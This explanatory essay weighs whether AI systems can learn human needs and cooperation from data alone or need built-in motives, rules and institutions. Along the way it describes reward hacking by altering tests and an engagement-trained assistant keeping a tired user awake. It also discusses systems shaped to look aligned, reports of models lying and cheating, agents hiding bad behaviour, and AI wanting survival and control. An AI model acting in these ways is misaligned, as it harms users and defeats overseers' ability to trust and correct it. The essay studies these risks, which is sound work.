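# Can AI Systems Learn Human Needs and Lasting Cooperation from Data Alone, or Do They Need Explicit Structure?

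## What the dispute is about

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire almost everything they can do from data rather than from hand-written rules. A model picks up patterns, such as how people describe grief or how a negotiation usually goes, from text that people have written and later from people's judgements of its answers. Companies now give these systems longer tasks and let them deal with one another, and researchers disagree about how much models can learn this way. Some expect that a system with enough data will grasp what people want and settle into steady, cooperative behaviour. Others think designers have to add explicit structure, meaning anything other than more data that they deliberately include to shape behaviour.

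The data-only view consists of two claims. The first, about understanding, is that a system that learns from enough human writing and behaviour will come to represent what people need. The second, about conduct, is that such a system will act so that the people and agents it deals with do better together than they would by working against each other, and will keep doing so when circumstances change or cheating becomes advantageous. The claim about conduct is stated mostly by its critics. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) disputes what it calls an "implicit bet" in AI research that greater capability will eventually bring cooperation, just as it brought better reasoning and coding. The claim about understanding has more open defenders, some of whom argue that human values are natural abstractions, concepts that many different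 learners would form because of patterns in the world.

The claim that AI systems can learn human needs from data is separate from the claim that they can learn lasting cooperation the same way. Suppose a woman is chatting with an assistant at one in the morning. Her messages have grown short and full of typos, she has mentioned a shift that starts at seven, and she has written twice that she ought to go to bed. If asked whether she is tired, the assistant will answer correctly. But suppose its developer rewarded long conversations during training. The assistant ends every reply with a question she will find hard to leave, and at two she is still typing. It can recognize that she is tired, but it still keeps her talking. More data about tired people would not help her, because under that reward the assistant would only get better at predicting which question keeps her awake.

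A defender of learning from data can answer that the developer rewarded the wrong thing, and that ratings collected from users the next morning would have produced a different habit. That may well be right, but someone would still have to decide to ask the next morning, and the two sides disagree partly about whether such a decision counts as more data or as structure.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) say an agent has understanding if it adequately takes into account the consequences of actions, the behaviour of others, or the beliefs and preferences behind that behaviour. Used this way, the word implies nothing about an inner life, and trial and error or evolution can produce understanding without deliberate reasoning. They list understanding with communication, commitment and institutions as capabilities that cooperation may require. Cooperation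 can also work with very little understanding. In many places, drivers settled on one side of the road before any law required it, and a driver can keep to that side while knowing almost nothing about the other drivers.

### How current models learn

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (the weights) that turn text into a prediction. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the network on an enormous body of text. At each point the network outputs probabilities for the next fragment of a word. An algorithm compares these with the fragment that actually follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that fragment more likely next time. To predict well across novels, forum posts and medical advice, a network has to capture a good deal about people, including how they write when exhausted. Nothing in this stage favours kindness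 over cruelty, so a pretrained model can continue a con man's letter as fluently as a nurse's.

The second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's judgements. Raters compare several answers to the same prompt and rank them. Since raters cannot read the millions of answers that training requires, developers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which can score any answer. In the usual method, the higher answer A scores relative to answer B, the more likely a rater is to prefer A. The developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) explain in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* that this approach is attractive because rankings can convey values nobody knows how to define. For example, raters can steer a model away from toxic language without anyone defining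 what counts as toxic in every possible sentence.

Developers also train systems on tasks with reinforcement learning. The system acts, observes the result and receives a reward, such as one point if the program it wrote passes its tests and none if it fails. Over many attempts, training makes the behavior that raised the total reward more likely. Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. A persistent risk is reward hacking, in which a system earns the reward in a way its designers did not intend, such as by altering the tests.

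What a model learns therefore depends on the text, the raters and what people chose to score. Trivedi and colleagues object that every stage relies on something that does not adapt to the model, whether text, a frozen reward model or a fixed test, whereas people and rival systems do adapt.

### Preferences and needs

Most of the signals in this process record preferences. A preference is what a person chooses or says they would choose, such as the answer a rater ranks first or the video someone keeps watching. A need is what a person requires to live well, whether or not they choose it or ask for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, philosophers who write about need stress that we often want what we do not need and may not want what we do need. The woman at her keyboard needs sleep, even though her behavior suggests she prefers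 another reply.

Philosophers dispute what makes something a need. Brian Barry held that every claim of need is shorthand for "A needs X in order to Y", so its moral weight depends entirely on the purpose Y. An arsonist may need a match, but that need doesn't justify giving him one. David Wiggins answered that some needs are categorical, because people must have certain things to avoid harm, and that asking what these needs are for misunderstands the word. In *To Have a Need*, Colton (2023) proposes instead that having a need for something means, roughly, that the expected quality of one's life depends on whether one gets it. The difference between standing and present needs also matters for any system that is supposed to notice needs. Everyone has a standing need for sleep, but only someone who has gone without it has a present need that gives others a reason to act. A system could learn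 that everyone needs sleep and still fail to detect when a particular person has gone without it.

The obvious danger of serving needs instead of preferences is paternalism. James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who must choose between exercise equipment, which would protect their health, and an extension to their library, which they value more. It would be odd to insist on the equipment just because health is a need and books are only a wish. An assistant that ended every conversation at midnight to protect users' sleep would make the same mistake with a night nurse who has a report to finish. The line between needs and wants also changes over time. Refrigeration and internet access were once plainly wants, but many people now consider them needs.

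Preferences also change. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a system optimised for engagement changes its users' tastes and beliefs, so it partly shapes the observed choices it satisfies. This makes it harder to learn people's needs through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from observed behaviour.

### Where structure can sit

The debate over machine morality has long used different terms. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) divided the field into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. A top-down designer encodes a moral theory or a list of rules. A bottom-up designer lets a system acquire its standards from examples and experience. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) expressed doubts about both. Moral principles often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, and an action's consequences continue indefinitely, so no computer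 can add them all up. The researchers thought raising a machine like a child was more practicable, though that process is not very reliable with children.

Tennant and colleagues treat the division as a continuum. They put human-feedback training at the bottom-up end, because it doesn't state any moral principle directly to the model, and they recommend an approach between the two ends. Their scale describes how a single agent acquires moral standards, but it covers arrangements among agents less fully. For this dispute, it is more useful to ask which of three places a designer puts the structure in.

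A designer can build explicit structure into the learner as a motive, such as a reward or drive that makes it dislike unequal outcomes. In the case of the sleepless user, the developer might subtract points for conversations that continue after someone has said goodnight. The system still learns from experience how to act on the motive.

Structure can also be a set of written rules or values that developers train a model on or show to it. In Constitutional AI, a method that the company Anthropic introduced, language models judge another model's answers against such principles, and their judgements train the reward model in place of human rankings. A developer can also put a rule like "protect people's privacy" into the instructions a model receives. Tennant and colleagues count that bare instruction as top-down and Constitutional AI as a hybrid with a good deal of learning in it, so the same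 sentence could fall into either category depending on how the developer uses it.

The last place to put structure is around the agents. A mechanism is a change to the situation agents act in, such as repetition, reputation, a mediator or a contract, that can make cooperation worthwhile for them. An institution is a lasting set of mechanisms and norms, with someone or something that enforces them. For our user, this might be a regulator that fines companies for features that keep people online against their stated wishes. This kind of structure matters most when several parties have a claim. Dafoe and colleagues call the fit between a person and their machine a "vertical" problem, because the person's wishes have priority. Problems between parties whose preferences all count are "horizontal", and solving the vertical problem for everyone doesn't solve these. For example, two assistants that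 each serve their own user perfectly can still compete for the last table in a restaurant.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory's standard way to show why is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences. Trivedi and colleagues use restaurant bookings as an illustration, which suits the subject of this report better than prison sentences. Two assistants book tables for different diners. Each can cooperate by holding only the table it needs, or defect by holding several and releasing the spares late. The first number in each cell is the payoff to assistant A, and the second is the payoff to assistant B.

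| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent defects when it takes the action that benefits itself at the other's expense. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting in either case, so game theorists call defection A's dominant action. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Situations like this, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do worse if none cooperates than if all do, are called social dilemmas.

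A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either assistant could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one defects, that is not an equilibrium either, because the other could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the two meet once, since an assistant that switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. A stable outcome therefore need not be cooperative, and in this table it gives each assistant 1 instead of the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

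An assistant that cares only about its own payoff would defect here even if it could perfectly predict the other player's move and wishes. Knowing the payoffs helps more in other games, but Dafoe and colleagues point out that it is often not enough even when nobody is tempted to cheat. In the Stag Hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but each may hunt a hare instead for fear that the other will.

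The effect of explicit structure on the payoffs depends on whether it is built into an assistant's motives, set by a contract or written as a principle. If an assistant has a built-in motive to maximise the sum of both payoffs, cooperation becomes its dominant action, because the sum is 4 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 3 rather than 2 if the other defects. But it will also keep cooperating with a defector, which leaves its own user with 0. A contract that takes 2 points from anyone who defects makes cooperation dominant for both assistants, provided somebody can detect the defection and collect the penalty. A written principle against holding spare tables doesn't change the payoffs, so it can only work through the effect that training on the document has on the assistant's behaviour.

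### The range of positions

Few people think AI systems should rely only on data or only on explicit rules. No major developer builds assistants without written principles and chosen rewards, as a data-only approach would require. A system run entirely on hand-written rules would lose the learning that made AI systems useful. Trivedi and colleagues expect the methods they criticise to remain effective in narrow domains, and they grant that spreading decisions over many agents guarantees nothing by itself.

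Recent proposals differ mainly in emphasis. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that agents are prone to failures of cooperation if they can reason only about satisfying individual preferences and not about shared norms and values. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) focuses on the institutions that govern how agents deal with one another, but cautions that rules can make a group of agents more effective without ensuring that its goals are worthwhile. Both proposals still rely on models that have learned a great deal from data.

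The dispute is about what must be added to learning from data, and where to add it. Someone who wants the tired woman to get to bed could change the assistant's reward, write it a rule, or hold its developer responsible for her lost sleep. Researchers disagree about which of these would keep working under pressure, and about how much a better learner would achieve without them.

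## The case for learning from data alone

The fullest argument that data could be enough comes from John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who thinks it probably won't be. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) imagined companies that keep feeding data and computing power to neural networks and stick with whatever works in practice. He asked whether such a system might end up aligned, meaning that it pursues what people value, without anyone having worked out how to make it do so. He put the chance at about 10%, and thought this might still be higher than the chance of success for many deliberate proposals.

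### Why a good predictor might represent values

Wentworth begins with a difficulty for his own side. A computer model that tracked every molecule in a town could predict what the townspeople will buy and whom they will mourn, so it would contain everything there is to know about their values. But nobody could read those values off, because they would be spread across the positions of countless molecules. So besides predictive power, we need a way to pick out the part of the model that corresponds to the values, which Wentworth calls the embedding.

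In practice, the same difficulty doesn't arise for trees, though one would expect it to. Researchers have found networks, trained only to predict, in which a single neuron or a simple pattern across a few neurons responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that real networks have to summarise because they don't have the capacity to track molecules. Most facts about a tree, such as the exact position of each cell in its bark, have no detectable effect across a field, because noise in between wipes it out. He calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises everything about a thing that matters far away from it, and if the summary is much the same whichever faraway place one chooses. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different learners should arrive at similar summaries, because the noise is a feature of the world.

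Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* gives a clear example, a box of gas. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds. An observer who is even slightly unsure of those speeds at the start can soon predict the gas's behavior only from its total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. This holds whether the observer is a person, an alien or a superintelligent machine.

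Human values are a harder case than gas. Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction, like "tree", and that humans have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. If so, a system that predicts a world full of people would contain a compact representation of what they value, because that takes less computation than predicting each person's behaviour from scratch. In 2020 he gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

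Wentworth has since said that most readers took this to mean more than he intended. He is confident that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, because people care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly anyone cares about quantum fields or about a category such as "head or thumb but no other body part". He later said that his 70% estimate had covered this narrower claim together with the hypothesis itself, and raised the estimate to at least 85%. He is much less sure that the values themselves are natural abstractions, since cultures disagree about values far more than about what counts as a tree. The correction matters here because a system could share all our concepts, including sleep, tiredness and work, and still have no compact representation of how much a tired person's sleep should count against her wish to keep talking.

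Language models may have an easier route to a concept of human values. One reviewer of the essay pointed out that a system trained on text doesn't need the hypothesis to acquire one, because it has read people using the phrase. But people use it in contradictory ways. The reviewer would not want to live with a machine that maximised "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the words, and expected a lot of performative virtue from it. He also admitted that ten examples wouldn't be enough for him to recognise the concept an ideal philosopher might reach after long reflection.

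Another reviewer restated the case in terms of how much data a learner needs. Observations of people are plentiful, while explicit judgements about what is good are scarce. The reviewer argued that if those judgements are simple to state in terms of what the system already knows about people, pretraining on a great deal of human behaviour could reduce the feedback needed to teach it human values, though not to zero. I think this version is the most defensible, and it doesn't require every culture to share one set of values.

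### Do different models converge?

If the hypothesis is correct, networks with different designs and training data should come to represent the world in similar ways, which researchers can test. Most recent work on this starts from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They suggested that as networks grow and improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text.

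To test this, a researcher can show a vision model 1,001 pictures and a language model the matching captions. Each model produces an internal pattern of activity for each item, and the researcher lists the item's neighbours, the ten other items with the closest patterns. If the picture of a beagle has the same neighbours in the vision model as its caption has in the language model, the same items resemble the beagle in both models. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance, since each list contains ten of the 1,000 other items. Other measures compare the overall shape of the two sets of patterns.

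*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the global measures are misleading because they rise with the size of the networks, even when the networks have nothing in common. In an idealised case, the score that unrelated networks get on a common global measure is roughly their width divided by the number of items. With 10,000 items, doubling the width from 500 to 1,000 would raise this chance score from about 5% of the maximum to about 10%. Depth adds a second error, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have many more chances to get a high score by luck.

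Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They scramble the pairing, so that the vision model's response to a beagle might be paired with the language model's response to a caption about a bridge, and recompute the similarity. Repeating this many times shows how high a score can get by chance. When a study reports the best match between layers, they also take the best match in each shuffle. They count any score below the resulting threshold as zero. After this correction, the convergence that earlier work found with global measures largely disappears. Agreement about which items are neighbours remains, including between vision and language models, but agreement about the distances between neighbours does not.

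This result partly supports Wentworth's side. Different networks do seem to group things in similar ways, as they would if they shared a set of concepts. But the result covers only which things are near each other, and values depend heavily on how much one thing matters relative to another. For example, two models could agree that a white lie is close to tact but disagree about how close it is to fraud.

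Other recent papers are also cautious. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accepts that better models tend to be more alike, but reports no consensus on what they are converging to. According to *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026), most results suggest that models trained for a similar task sometimes converge to some degree. This is much weaker than a universal law of convergence. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have studied vision and language models far more than models that predict what happens after an action. An assistant that deals with people also needs to make such predictions.

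Agreement among AI models doesn't establish that they agree with humans, so brain research is relevant. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out a test. If models are approaching a true picture of reality and human brains hold the same picture, whatever makes models more alike should also make them more like brains. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) focuses mostly on people. It examines whether a rotation, which preserves distances, can translate one person's brain-scan patterns for images into another's, and describes a method that recovers a shared space from the scans themselves. This bears on whether people see alike, as the hypothesis requires, but people who see images alike may still want different things.

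Some critics doubt that the most important concepts will transfer. They argue that even if a machine learns the concept of a tree well, love and humour may be natural only for a mind built like a human one. Wentworth grants that concepts depend on what a learner has encountered. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but he thinks they would recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they saw it. He expects AI concepts to be ones people could grasp, at least until machines have enough computing power to handle concepts too large for a human mind.

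The research programme is unfinished. In *Natural Abstractions*, Jenner, Lang and Chan (2023) formalised several of the programme's proofs and criticised its progress and its relevance to alignment. In his 2025 update, Wentworth says he would like a test that trains several kinds of network on several datasets from the physical world and looks for what they all represent and how they represent it. He calls that side of the work wide open.

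### From representing values to pursuing them

After pretraining, a network is trained on people's judgements, which are at best a proxy for what they value. Wentworth hopes that if pretraining has left the network with a compact representation of human values, this further training may simply connect the network's behaviour to it, because that representation already predicts fairly well which answers score highly.

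The obvious objection is that another concept may predict raters' judgements better. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2023 Version* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who points out that raters' errors are regular and predictable, so the best explanation of their judgements includes the errors. Imagine raters who compare answers to medical questions and tend to prefer the more reassuring one. "What is good for the patient" might predict 95 of every 100 rankings, and "what raters find reassuring" might predict 99. After twenty rankings a network can hardly tell these apart, so it may well use whichever concept it already has. After a million, the first concept has mispredicted 50,000 rankings and the second 10,000, so training will favour the second.

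Wentworth replies that the data might be noisy enough to hide the difference. It would have to be good enough to direct the network to its concept of human values, yet too poor for the network to work out how the raters actually judge. He admits that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions. His reply also complicates the case for relying on data, because more text about people helps, but more feedback with the same bias makes the outcome he hopes for less likely.

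His second reply is that developers might find a training objective that works by trial and error, trying many and keeping the systems that seem to do what people want. But developers face the same problem, because they can only select systems that look well behaved. Wentworth expects this to be the main way the path fails, producing a system that training has shaped to look right, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone.

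A more basic objection is that a system can represent a value without adopting it as a goal, just as a detective can understand a murderer's motives without acquiring them. Wentworth agrees that pointing a system at the right concept is harder than getting it to learn the concept, and most of his doubt is about this step. Given a simple embedding of human values, he puts the chance that training latches on to it at 10–20%. Multiplied by his 70%, that gives 7–14%, which fits his overall figure of about 10%. He halves the overall figure for the long run, because the system would then have to help align its successors and nobody could check whether it was aligned. In 2023 he repeated the 10% and said that he expects the part about natural abstractions to work, but expects failure in the part about rewarding networks and fixing problems as they appear.

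He would instead like to learn to read a network's internal concepts, find a suitable target among them and direct the system towards it. Data would supply the concept, but a person would choose it and connect it to the system's behaviour, so his preferred plan involves explicit structure.

### Whether caring is a small step from understanding

Kaj Sotala thinks the gap between representing what people want and acting on it may be small. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (Sotala, 2023) starts with how people cooperate. Two people carrying a table across a room rarely discuss who takes which end. Each imagines what the other would agree to, and they pick the ends that give them the shortest total walk. Shoppers do something similar when they stand in line and greet the cashier. In Sotala's account, people constantly simulate one another, and social life would stop working if they didn't.

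Sotala suggests that caring about someone uses the same simulation, with a reward attached to the other person's imagined satisfaction. He has no interest in ball-jointed dolls, but when he hears that a friend who collects them has a new one, he imagines her pleasure and that pleases him. If she lost interest in dolls, he would want to know so that he could stop telling her about them. An AI system that follows instructions well already needs to predict what people want, so Sotala infers that progress in capability may deliver most of what alignment requires. He also notes that animals learn faster once they realise they are being trained and start trying to work out what the trainer wants, which suggests that the ability to work out what others want is simple and natural.

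One of his examples shows how much depends on the addition. If a despot and a servant carry the table, the despot takes the nearer end and the servant walks further. Each simulates the other accurately, and they coordinate without a word even if they hate each other, but this understanding leaves the servant no better off. Sotala claims that the missing part is small, which may be true, but somebody still has to put it in. He suggests making it the AI's sole motivation, perhaps supplemented by a drive such as curiosity, and that amounts to building in a motive. If his hypothesis is right, such a motive would be easy to add, but the hypothesis gives less reason to think that one would appear from data alone.

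Sotala raises several difficulties himself. People may find it easy to feel for others because they model other minds with the same machinery they use for their own, and language models don't share that machinery. He answers that language models already simulate people fairly well despite their different design, and that some autistic people learn to understand others through explicit models of behaviour. He also concedes that caring sometimes means overriding a preference, as parents do with small children, and that cultures differ about when this is right. So a system that fulfilled preferences perfectly could still neglect needs. A system might also attach itself to one person or group and ignore everyone else. Two assistants, each devoted to its own diner, would then compete for restaurant tables again.

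### Upbringing and cooperation on a large scale

Wentworth and Sotala mostly discuss one system and the people it serves. Scott Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, also offers a reason to expect cooperation. He argues that training data and training procedure shape what a capable AI system becomes more than its hardware, learning algorithm or network design do. He expects that a system trained in a way that resembled a human childhood, with a loving family and peers to get along with, would turn out much less alien than most alignment researchers suppose.

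Viteri accepts that chips and brains differ in many ways, but argues that only a small range of possible minds work well. Accurate image classifiers, for example, tend to develop the same curve detectors. He argues that because values are made out of concepts, whatever pushes successful minds towards the same concepts may also push them towards similar values.

Viteri imagines octopuses that invent the transformer, the network design behind current language models. He expects that by then they would have reasonably human values. To get that far, they would have needed chip factories, global supply lines and some system of prices, all of which require cooperation among enormous numbers of octopuses. Cooperation gets harder as the group grows, since one defector can ruin things for everyone. Viteri sees a parallel in human history, in which people have learned to cooperate in ever larger groups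 and have also extended moral concern to more people.

Viteri recognises that the weak step in his argument is the one from cooperation to human values. A civilisation devoted to making paperclips could coordinate very well, and he leaves the argument against that possibility for later. The pressure to cooperate in his story also comes mainly from circumstances. The octopuses have to trade, and groups that cooperate must out-compete groups that don't. A price system is an institution, so if he is right about the octopuses, his story supports building institutions around AI at least as much as it supports relying on data.

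He doesn't think the process will save us by itself either. Computers are so fast that an AI system could become able to destroy people long before pressure to cooperate well had shaped it. He expects AI to become smart before it becomes wise, and compares alignment researchers to good parents. But parents choose much of what a child experiences, and a curriculum chosen to produce kindness is already close to explicit structure.

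### Whether a nearly aligned system would correct itself

The case for learning from data would be much weaker if small errors grew. A system that is slightly wrong about what people want might build or train a successor that is further off, and so on. But alignment could have a basin of attraction, a region around the target from which a system moves closer to it.

Paul Christiano gave an early version of this reply, which Wei Dai quotes in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*. An agent generally prefers to build agents that share its preferences, so if its copy of human preferences is distorted, the distortion will persist. A corrigible agent, one that accepts correction, instead prefers to build agents that share its overseer's preferences, even where its own still differ. Suppose both agents start with an error of 8%. The first passes on the full 8% every time. If the second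 halves the error with each generation, its successors are off by 4%, then 2%, then 1%.

Roger Dearnaley extended the idea to any sufficiently capable system whose goals are close enough to what people want. In *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* (2024) he wrote that working through it had convinced him that alignment was a good deal easier than he had assumed. Such a system could work out that its makers were fallible, that it probably has flaws, and that they would want those flaws fixed. It would then start learning their values of its own accord. His follow-up, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024), breaks this reasoning into 23 steps and sets out what has to be true for it to work:

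- The system has to be willing to change its own goals, and to stay willing after each change. It can't consult its current goals about this, because they will always favour themselves. It has to treat the question as one of evidence about which goals come closer to what its makers would want on reflection.
- It has to care what people want. Dearnaley says plainly that the system must already be approximately aligned here.
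- The changes have to bring net progress without taking the system out of the basin along the way. That is a difficult research project in psychology and engineering, so the system, the people working with it, or both together must be highly capable.

Whether a system is in the basin depends partly on how self-interested it is. A system as self-interested as an evolved animal might follow every step, agree that its selfishness was a construction flaw and decide to keep it. Dearnaley expects that a system with only a little self-interest would give it up. There is a threshold between these two levels, near which a small difference decides the outcome. This is a particular worry for language models because they learn from text by and about self-interested people.

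The central step in Dearnaley's follow-up is that a made thing gets its purpose from its maker, so an intelligent machine would see that its purpose is to serve the people who built it. A commenter pointed out that the reason a thing exists is different from the aim it pursues. A system could understand that its makers had given it the wrong goal and see no reason to change it. Dearnaley agreed that the hard part is getting a system to act consistently as if its purpose were to do what people want. He added that a value learner converges by construction, because it starts from the premise that it should act in line with human values and only has to find out what they are. Data can then correct its beliefs about those values, but can't supply the premise.

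The size of the basin is also unknown. Dearnaley supposed that a developer would have to make a really bad mistake to miss it, but another commenter asked whether such a mistake might be "just the way most human projects go on the first try". When Dearnaley questioned GPT-4, a model from 2023, about parts of the reasoning, it reproduced most of them, and he judged the model close to the basin but perhaps not quite inside. This informal check tested whether the model could give the argument, which even a thoroughly selfish system might do.

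Even inside the basin, it is unclear whose wishes the system would converge on. Dearnaley considers groups ranging from a tribe of fifty people to all of the roughly eight billion people alive, and leaves the choice to research that the AI system and its makers would do together.

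## The case for building social motives into the learner

Dearnaley's value learner starts by assuming that it should act on human values, and uses data only to learn what those values are. Researchers who favour built-in motives think people learn kindness in much the same way. A child learns from experience who needs comforting and how to take turns. In their view, these lessons work only because the child already wants to be liked and dislikes seeing others upset. A learner without those drives could have the same experiences and learn what others need without caring about them.

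Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains produce motives, makes this argument in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He imagines someone with no social drives watching a man called Ahmed in a queue. The observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that queueing gets it in a few minutes, and that nobody minds. An observer who already likes ice cream may then join the queue, but nothing in the scene makes the observer care whether Ahmed gets any. Knowing more about Ahmed's thoughts wouldn't change this, since hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking. Most people react to Ahmed, perhaps by feeling sorry for him or by deciding that the queue is for losers, and Byrnes attributes this to an innate drive to fit in and follow norms.

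Byrnes thinks people find it so hard to imagine lacking social motives that they misjudge selfish learners. If cooperation serves an agent's own interest in 95 situations out of 100, many people expect an agent that has learned to cooperate in those 95 to cooperate in the other five too. Byrnes sees no reason why it should, because it cooperated only out of self-interest. He also mentions psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others and, by his account, taught them to fake empathy better.

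### Why language models seem nice anyway

This reasoning seems to imply that language models, which have no innate drives, will be callous. Byrnes agrees that most current models aren't, and he attributes this to their imitating people differently from how people imitate one another. People copy when they want to. A teenager is more likely to take up skateboarding if someone she admires does it, and less likely if someone she despises does. A pretrained model needs no such wish, because learning to predict people's text turns observations of them directly into behaviour. Friendly messages on the internet are rarely the first step in a ruthless plan, so the friendliness a model copies from them is mostly genuine.

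Byrnes uses invented figures to show how much he thinks pretraining contributes. A network with random weights might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of getting a hard proof right. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. On these figures, pretraining multiplies the chance of success by 10⁴⁷ and all the later training by only 300. The later stages mostly select among behaviors that the model already picked up from people.

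Human feedback and training on checkable problems can still select for the wrong behaviour. Human feedback removes a good deal of grumpy and incoherent behaviour, but raters can't tell whether a model's niceness will last once betrayal would benefit it. Training on checkable problems rewards success however the model achieves it, so Byrnes expects it to favour ruthlessness. He cites reports from heavy users that the reasoning models of the time lied and cheated more than their predecessors. Developers can repair tasks that reward cheating, but he doesn't know whether they can remove the effect entirely. He would worry more if models got more of their abilities from such rewards and less from human text.

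His main forecast is about a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. It would learn as he thinks brains do, by reinforcement learning without this direct imitation, so it wouldn't start with kindness copied from people. He expects it to treat people as one more mechanism to exploit, unless its designers write a reward function that makes it value niceness and norm-following for their own sake. He guesses that the human genome does this with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are. He doesn't think training a network to score behaviour as good or bad could replace them, because an agent could earn the same reward by hiding bad behaviour as by avoiding it. He thinks the reward has to depend on what the agent is thinking as well as on what it does.

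The strength of this objection to relying on data depends on where an AI system gets its abilities. Byrnes himself attributes the good behaviour of systems that mostly imitate to the data.

### An accident of primate evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that human kindness depended on a lucky shortcut. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and brains are very hard to predict. But their brains were much alike, so each could pretend to be someone else and notice what they then thought. This pretence was never fully separate from their own feelings, which is why people wince when they see somebody else drop a rock on a toe. A network in training doesn't have this shortcut, because it starts with nothing like a human brain to use as a template. It has to model creatures unlike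 itself, and it could predict their pain accurately without anything like a wince.

Byrnes rejects theories in which empathy arises by default, and thinks compassion comes from a short piece of reward code. If he is right, researchers could find that code and copy it into an AI. But if compassion is a by-product of the way primates model other minds, a copied reward might not be enough unless the AI also modelled minds in a similar way. This second account fits Sotala's view that, at least for people, it is a small step from simulating others to caring about them.

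Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea, which Viteri found promising, of raising an AI like a child. They accept that culture changed human values, and think the Christian belief that God made everyone played a real part in ending most slavery. But culture had these effects by acting on human brains. Another species would have responded differently to each event, and its later history would have diverged from ours. This argument is harder to apply to a language model, which is trained on the results of human history and doesn't have to live through it. They answer that a system shaped by predicting text and solving artificial problems will still arrive at its goals by its own odd route. They think kindness is more likely to be found in an alien society than to appear spontaneously in such a system.

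### Choosing which drives to copy

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, proposed starting with the drives that people share with other mammals. They divided human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of culture. An AI system would begin with a rough version of the mammalian values, then refine it by observing people and reading what they have written. Without that starting point, they warned, a household robot might correctly infer that the family cat is nutritious and cook it. A robot that started with some notion of attachment should need fewer examples to learn not to do this. However, their list of mammalian emotions includes anger and territoriality as well as love and playfulness, so a designer would have to choose which ones to build in.

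A similar plan is to identify the computations in the human brain that make most people care about others, sometimes called prosocial algorithms, and build refined versions into AI. Many safety proposals already depend on something unspecified in the typical human brain, because they rely on a person to oversee the machine and hardly anyone would give that job to a psychopath. Supporters of the plan hope to copy altruism and leave out envy, though they admit that some motives may be hard to separate, such as love for a neighbour and hatred of the man who killed him.

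The more serious objection is that human goodwill seems to work best among rough equals. People's treatment of farm animals suggests that it weakens when one side has far more power. An AI system far more capable than people might inherit our tendency to neglect the weak along with our social instincts. Researchers could investigate this on a small scale by giving some agents much more computing power than others and checking whether the stronger agents remain prosocial.

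Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 for his work on neural networks, thinks AI should care for people as a mother cares for her baby. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he told a conference in August 2025, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *'They're going to be much smarter than us'*. He expects superintelligent systems to want to survive and gain more control, so he doesn't think people can keep them subservient. Fortune (2025) reported that a mother and her baby were the only example he could cite of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

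Hinton's example fits Byrnes's argument because evolution supplied the mother's instinct, so her baby doesn't have to train her from scratch. But designers can learn from this only what kind of thing they need, and they still don't have the code for it. Mothers also favour their own children and overrule them for their own good, which is harder to accept when those being cared for are adults who know what they want.

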